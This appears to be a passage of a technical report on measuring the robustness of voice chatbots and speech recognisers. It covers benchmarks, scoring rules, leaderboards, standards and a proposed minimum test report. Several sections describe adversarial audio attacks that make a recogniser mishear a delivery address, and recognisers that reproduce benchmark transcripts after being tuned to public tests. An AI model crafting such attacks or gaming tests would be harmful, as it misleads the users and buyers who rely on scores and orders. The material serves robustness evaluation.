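*PARSA-Bench* offers some evidence that asking an audio model to transcribe a request as a separate task is a poor way to find out what it understood. When Ranjbar Kalahroodi and colleagues gave the models the correct text along with the audio, it fixed 48% of the wrong intents on requests the model had transcribed worse than its median, and 42% on the other requests. If the transcripts accurately showed what the models had understood, the correct text should have helped much less where the transcript was already good. The evidence is fairly weak,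 because even the better transcripts from some of these models contained many errors.

Testers therefore have to score a speech-to-speech system on the values in its tool calls, the final state of the database, and the reply the caller hears. To estimate how much speech itself lowers the rate of consistent success, *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* divides the rate in spoken conversations by the rate in typed ones. A ratio of 1 means that speech doesn't lower the rate, and a ratio below 0.7 suggests that the system isn't ready for voice. The ratio has the same weakness as the relative drop, since a system that fails most typed tasks can still have a ratio of 1.

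Which measure a tester needs depends on the question:

| Question | Measure | Usable for speech-to-speech systems |
|---|---|---|
| Does the recogniser write the words the user said? | Word error rate | no |
| Does the recogniser get names, numbers and addresses right? | Entity accuracy | only by checking tool calls and replies |
| Does the chatbot know what the user wants? | Accuracy for each intent, including requests to reject | yes |
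| Does it send the right command? | Exact match of the tool call | yes |
| Does the reply suit the user's request? | Response appropriateness | yes |
| Does stress change the reply? | Response consistency, with two clean runs as the baseline | yes |
| Does the caller get the right result without a prohibited action? | Task success | yes |
| Can the chatbot recover after mishearing? | Goal achievement after errors | only if the error shows in a reply or tool call |
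| How much harm does a certain stress do? | Drop in any of these scores on matched input | yes, for the scores available |
| Can someone make the chatbot fail on purpose? | Attack success rate within a stated perturbation budget | yes |

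## Why there is no common robustness benchmark

No public benchmark measures speech recognition, understanding, replies and outcomes under both natural stress and attack. Testers have to combine several benchmarks, which differ in almost every choice that affects a score.

### What the main benchmarks cover

| Benchmark | What it scores | Stress | Voices | Judge | Attacks on the audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
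| Speech Robust Bench | Transcript | Noise at 10 to 40 dB, echo, accents, distant microphones, sound effects | Mostly real | None (WER) | Yes |
| VoiceBench | Reply | Noise, echo, accents, speakers' mistakes | Real and synthetic | Model and programs | No |
| Chat-Audio Attacks | Reply | Changed words or emotion, audible and inaudible noise | Synthetic | Model, program and students | In name only |
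| From Text to Voice | Tool calls | Noise at 5 to 20 dB | Synthetic | Program and model | No |
| VoiceAgentBench | Tool calls and refusals | None | Synthetic | Programs and model | No |
| τ-Voice | Outcome and timing | Accents, noise, dropped audio, interruptions | Synthetic | Program and model | No |
| EVA-Bench | Outcome and conduct of the call | Accents, background noise, poor connection | Synthetic | Programs and models | No |

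Only Speech Robust Bench includes adversarial attacks computed against a particular system, but it evaluates nothing beyond the transcript. τ-Voice and EVA-Bench evaluate whole calls but include no adversarial audio.

Ivry and colleagues list what each kind of benchmark leaves untested. For example, a test of timing doesn't show whether a chatbot still acts at the right moment when the order system is slow or fails. Bogavelli and colleagues compare seven frameworks by their features, and their own is the only one with all of them. But they chose the features themselves, and the features don't include resistance to attack.

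### Different figures for the same model

Published robustness figures for the same model can differ widely between benchmarks. With all the stresses combined, GPT-Realtime-1.5 lost 26 points on the shop tasks in τ-Voice but at most 5 points in EVA-Bench. Both figures can be right because the benchmarks used different callers, tasks and stresses. A buyer therefore can't tell which of two models is more robust by comparing one model's drop in τ-Voice with the other's in EVA-Bench.

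The scoring rule alone can make a larger difference than that. *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes RobTest, which tests text classifiers on at least 100 altered versions of each sentence. The average score is the share of altered versions that the classifier gets right. The worst-case score counts a sentence as correct only if the classifier gets every version right. One classifier was 95.3% accurate on unaltered text. With the mildest changes, its average score was 90.1% and its worst-case score was 35.5%. Across all strengths of change, with more weight on the milder ones, the scores were 82.7% and 21.4%.

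A chatbot that gets the delivery address right in 95 of 100 noisy versions of a request scores 95% if the score is the average over all versions, and zero if it is the result on the worst version. A vendor could advertise either figure as "robustness".

### Two shared leaderboards

For speech recognition, the Open ASR Leaderboard has solved part of this problem. By March 2026, it had compared 86 systems from 26 organisations on 12 datasets (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025, *Open ASR Leaderboard*). Every transcript goes through the same normaliser, so differences in punctuation or number format have little effect on the ranking. To add a model, a developer submits a script with its results, and the maintainers check the script on their own machines before publishing them.

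The leaderboard's recordings are ordinary audiobooks, speeches, meetings and business calls. No stress is added to them, so the leaderboard can't measure how much accuracy falls when the same recording is degraded. Shah and colleagues object that natural recordings often mix several problems, such as a cheap microphone, a noisy room and an unfamiliar accent. If a recogniser does badly on them, its developer can't easily tell which problem to fix. The leaderboard also covers only transcripts, although it has included accuracy on key entities since December 2026.

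The nearest equivalent for speech-to-speech systems is the Speech to Speech Index, which the evaluation company Artificial Analysis launched in June 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*, it averages four scores with equal weight:

- **Speech reasoning:** the share of 1,000 spoken logic and counting questions that the system answers correctly. The questions use 23 synthetic voices.
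- **Customer service:** the share of τ-Voice tasks completed.
- **Preference:** a score based on live calls. A person completes the same scenario with two hidden systems, then picks one.
- **Task success:** the share of eligible live calls in which the system makes the right final tool call or calls.

The preference votes give each system an Elo rating, as in chess, and a formula turns this into a number from 0 to 100:

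Arena score = 100 ÷ (1 + 10^((800 − Elo) ÷ 400))

Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* ranks systems very differently on its overall index than by preference. Phonic 1.1 has the highest index score, 90.1, but only the fifth-highest preference rating. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live on its minimal setting has the highest preference rating but comes 20th of 22 on the index, with 62.8. Their preference ratings are only 27 points apart, so people would choose Gemini over Phonic about 54% of the time. However, Phonic completes 83% of customer service tasks and Gemini only 26%. For a company that takes orders, task completion should matter more than the slight preference.

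The index is not a robustness score either, because it doesn't separate clean from stressed results and includes no attacks. Artificial Analysis also describes a test called τ-Entity that comes closer. The chatbot phones a simulated customer to collect one value, such as an address. It makes the call once in regular conditions, once with heavy noise on the line and once with heavy speech effects, and gets credit only if the value is right all three times. The combined score doesn't show how much performance drops under noise or speech effects. A system with an independent 80% chance of success in each condition would score 51%, and so would one that succeeded 51% of the time in noise and every time in the other two conditions.

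### Attacks have to be made for each system

Organisers of a benchmark can mix café noise into recordings once and let everybody download the files, but this doesn't work for attacks, which testers must compute separately for each recogniser. For this reason, Shah and colleagues published most of their stressed recordings but not the attacked ones. An attack on one recogniser often fails on another, so if every developer used a file that makes Whisper write "fifty", other recognisers might look robust only because nobody had attacked them.

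A benchmark could instead publish the program that creates the attack, along with a perturbation budget. But only the developer of a commercial model can run a white-box attack on that model, so the benchmark would have to compare open models tested with the strongest attack to closed models tested with a weaker one. The same program can also work well against one defence and poorly against another, as the crude approximation of neural codecs showed.

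Someone also has to check that the attacked input still has its original meaning. Chen, Gao and colleagues asked people to assess sentences altered by three kinds of text attack, and on average only 20% to 31.5% were valid. In one film review, the attack changed "love" to "hate", and the classifier's new verdict was counted as an error. The same problem would arise in the delivery request if the attack were so strong that human listeners also heard "fifty". A common benchmark would need listening tests to exclude such cases.

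### Systems, judges and simulated callers change

A tester who keeps a copy of an open model can repeat the test a year later, but a commercial model runs on its provider's servers and can change without a change of name. When Artificial Analysis (2026) announced the index in June, GPT-Realtime-2 on its high setting took 2.33 seconds to start speaking, while the current leaderboard lists 1.14 seconds. The drop might reflect faster servers or a different measurement rather than a new model. The τ-Voice score is 39.8% in both lists, probably because nobody has repeated that test, so a reader can't tell whether the score still holds.

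Commercial cascades have more parts that can change. Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard* therefore dates its list of components. As of July 2026, the ElevenLabs system combined the company's own speech recognition and voice with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Replacing any of the three could change how noise affects the product.

Judges and scoring rules also change. Until March 2026, scores on the speech reasoning test excluded questions to which a system gave no response. Since then, those questions have counted as wrong. A system that responds to 900 of the 1,000 questions and gets 855 right would have scored 95% under the old rule but would score 85.5% under the new one. Artificial Analysis replaced the judge model at the same time and updated it again in May.

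The simulated caller in τ-Voice also changed, from GPT-4.1 in version 1.0 to GPT-5.5 in version 2.0, and the number of tasks fell from 278 to 150. Artificial Analysis therefore warns that scores from the two versions are not comparable. Even within version 2.0, GPT-Live gets extra instructions and a differently configured caller.

Changes to an index can reverse a ranking. In June, GPT-Realtime-1.5 led Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (high setting) by 72.0 to 69.5 on Artificial Analysis's index. It now trails by 68.8 to 70.9. In August, Artificial Analysis added preference and task success to the index and removed a test of turn-taking, on which GPT-Realtime-1.5 had done much better than Gemini. The results listed for the three original components still average to the June scores, so the reversal comes from the index rather than the models.

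Readers also can't easily reproduce the new score. Averaging the four results listed for GPT-Realtime-1.5 by the published formula gives 71.0, not the reported 68.8. Perhaps the table lists the model's result from τ-Voice 1.0 while the index uses version 2.0.

### Recognisers learn the public tests

A shared test needs public recordings so that anyone can repeat it, but developers can then train on those recordings or on very similar ones. In *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition*, Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird tested how often 11 open recognisers reproduce errors in the public transcripts of European Parliament speeches. The recognisers that reproduced these errors did so 18% to 30% of the time. In one recording, six of the 11 left out an audible "Thank you" that the public transcript also omits.

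Some recognisers also seem to identify which test a recording comes from by its audio. The public transcripts of the parliamentary recordings use "Mr", while those of LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobooks, use "Mister". Although the two sound identical, some recognisers produced the spelling used in each test's transcripts about 90% of the time.

Speech Robust Bench and Nvidia's noise test both use degraded LibriSpeech recordings. When Lebryk and colleagues silenced numbers in LibriSpeech recordings, some of the best-scoring recognisers still wrote the missing number in roughly 30% to 40% of cases. This can make them look more robust than they are.

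Private recordings make it harder to tune a model to a benchmark. Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) describes adding about 30 hours of speech from two data companies. The maintainers publish averages but no score for each dataset, so that developers can't tune a model to one of them.

But outsiders can't check private transcripts for errors, and the companies that supplied the recordings also sell training data, so a developer who buys similar recordings from them might gain an advantage. Hugging Face asked the companies not to pass on the test recordings and left those recordings out of the default average. This seems a sensible compromise, because anybody can reproduce the public score and compare it with the private one. Another check is to test on new recordings. When Lebryk and colleagues used speeches given after the recognisers were trained,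 many of the recognisers went back to writing what the speaker had said.

### The right stress depends on the use

No single score averaged over all conditions suits both a drive-through restaurant and a bank, because their chatbots face different problems. The restaurant's chatbot has to cope with engine noise and passengers talking, while the one on the bank's phone line has to cope with telephone-quality audio and with criminals who can play an audio file straight into the call.

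Even without added stress, rankings can change with the length of the recordings. In Srivastav and colleagues' results, ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 came seventh on short English recordings and first on long ones. A common benchmark should therefore publish a score for each condition and let companies apply their own weights. The Open ASR Leaderboard already lets users choose which datasets count towards the average. However, this helps a company only if the benchmark includes the conditions that company faces, and no benchmark can cover every company's conditions.

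### What official standards cover

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, has had a standard for testing spoken dialogue systems for more than twenty years. Its Recommendation P.851, *Subjective quality evaluation of telephone services based on spoken dialogue systems* (2003), explains how to run experiments in which people talk to a telephone service and then answer a questionnaire. It includes environmental factors among those that describe such a system. The ITU's catalogue lists P.851 as in force, and the ITU's *Subjective quality evaluation of text-based chatbots* (2022) still refers readers to it for speech.

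Supplement 24 to the same series, ITU's *Parameters describing the interaction with spoken dialogue systems* (2005), is also listed as in force. It defines measures that testers can extract from call records, including how the conversation flows and how well the speech technology performs. ITU (2011) extends these measures to systems that combine speech with other forms of input. These shared definitions are useful, but they don't include a common set of noisy recordings or attacks. P.851 and Supplement 24 are also much older than chatbots built on language models.

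The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has published documents that cover other parts of the problem. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), known as ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, is a technical report that gives background on existing methods. Technical reports set no requirements, so a company can't claim to have passed one. *Information technology — User interfaces — Voice commands* (2017) contains test methods for voice commands and the recogniser behind them, but not for whole conversations.

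ISO/IEC 23282, a newer standard on evaluating systems that process natural language, is still in draft. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is the German edition of the draft, and a comment round in Finland ended on 4 November 2026. ISO (2026) plans to include requirements for how testers implement each metric, which could settle matters such as text normalisation if the final version covers speech. However, the draft's stated purpose is to measure the quality of a system's results, so it may not cover noise or attacks.

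### A standard test or a standard report

The main argument for one standard test is that developers otherwise choose their own. Shah and colleagues point out that developers have published results on different benchmarks, or on parts of them, which makes their models hard to compare. A company can also pick the conditions that suit its product. A fixed test exposes every product to the same noise and lets researchers measure progress from year to year.

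A fixed test gives developers something to optimise for, it can't contain ready-made attacks, and its conditions will be wrong for many companies. A standard way of reporting avoids these problems because it doesn't prescribe the recordings. *SURE-EVAL* (2026) is a step in this direction. It keeps the software environment, hardware, model settings, output clean-up and versions of the scoring programs in one record that others can check. It uses AI agents to get each new model running, but the scoring follows fixed rules.

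A serious weakness of a standard report is that it doesn't make different tests comparable. If one company tests in English with café noise and another in Hindi with car noise, a buyer can't compare the results, even if both companies describe their tests perfectly. A company can also choose easy conditions, as long as it describes them honestly.

A standard report seems a better place to start than a standard test, since it works for any kind of chatbot and stays useful when models change. A standard test makes most sense for speech recognition under natural stress, where the same files work for every system. The Open ASR Leaderboard could add noise at fixed levels to its private recordings and report how much accuracy falls. Agreement on a standard test for attacks or task completion is probably much further away.

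### A minimum report

At a minimum, the report should contain enough for a reader to work out what caused the drop and for another tester to repeat the measurement. This is what it might look like for the delivery service, with invented results:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| System | Exact versions and settings of all components, with the dates of the test |
| Matched clean score | Right order for 94% of 500 requests in quiet and 81% in noise; 80 requests failed only in noise and 15 only in quiet |
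| Stress settings | Recorded café noise at an SNR of 5 dB, measured over the address |
| Normaliser | Name and version; "15" and "fifteen" count as the same number |
| Judge | A program checks the orders; a fixed version of a named model rates the replies, with a kappa of 0.8 against human ratings |
| Repeated trials | Five runs of each recording; 68% of noisy requests succeed every time |
| Attack budget | Changes at least 30 dB below the speech, by an attacker who knows the system and its defence; 12% of attempts produce an order to number 50 |
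| Speaker groups | Native speakers: 94% to 95% in quiet, 86% in noise. Other speakers: 93% in quiet, 76% in noise. 250 requests from each group |

The matched results show a drop of 13 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9 to 17. The drop is about twice as large for non-native speakers as for native speakers, a difference the overall score would not show.

A company that buys a commercial model can't run the white-box attack in the table. It should report a black-box attack instead and state how many calls the attacker could make.

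The company should choose the stress settings before seeing any results, to limit selective reporting. It should also publish the noise files and the scoring program, even if its customers' recordings must stay private. A competitor could then apply the same noise and scoring to its own calls, and a buyer could ask both companies to test one shared set of recordings.
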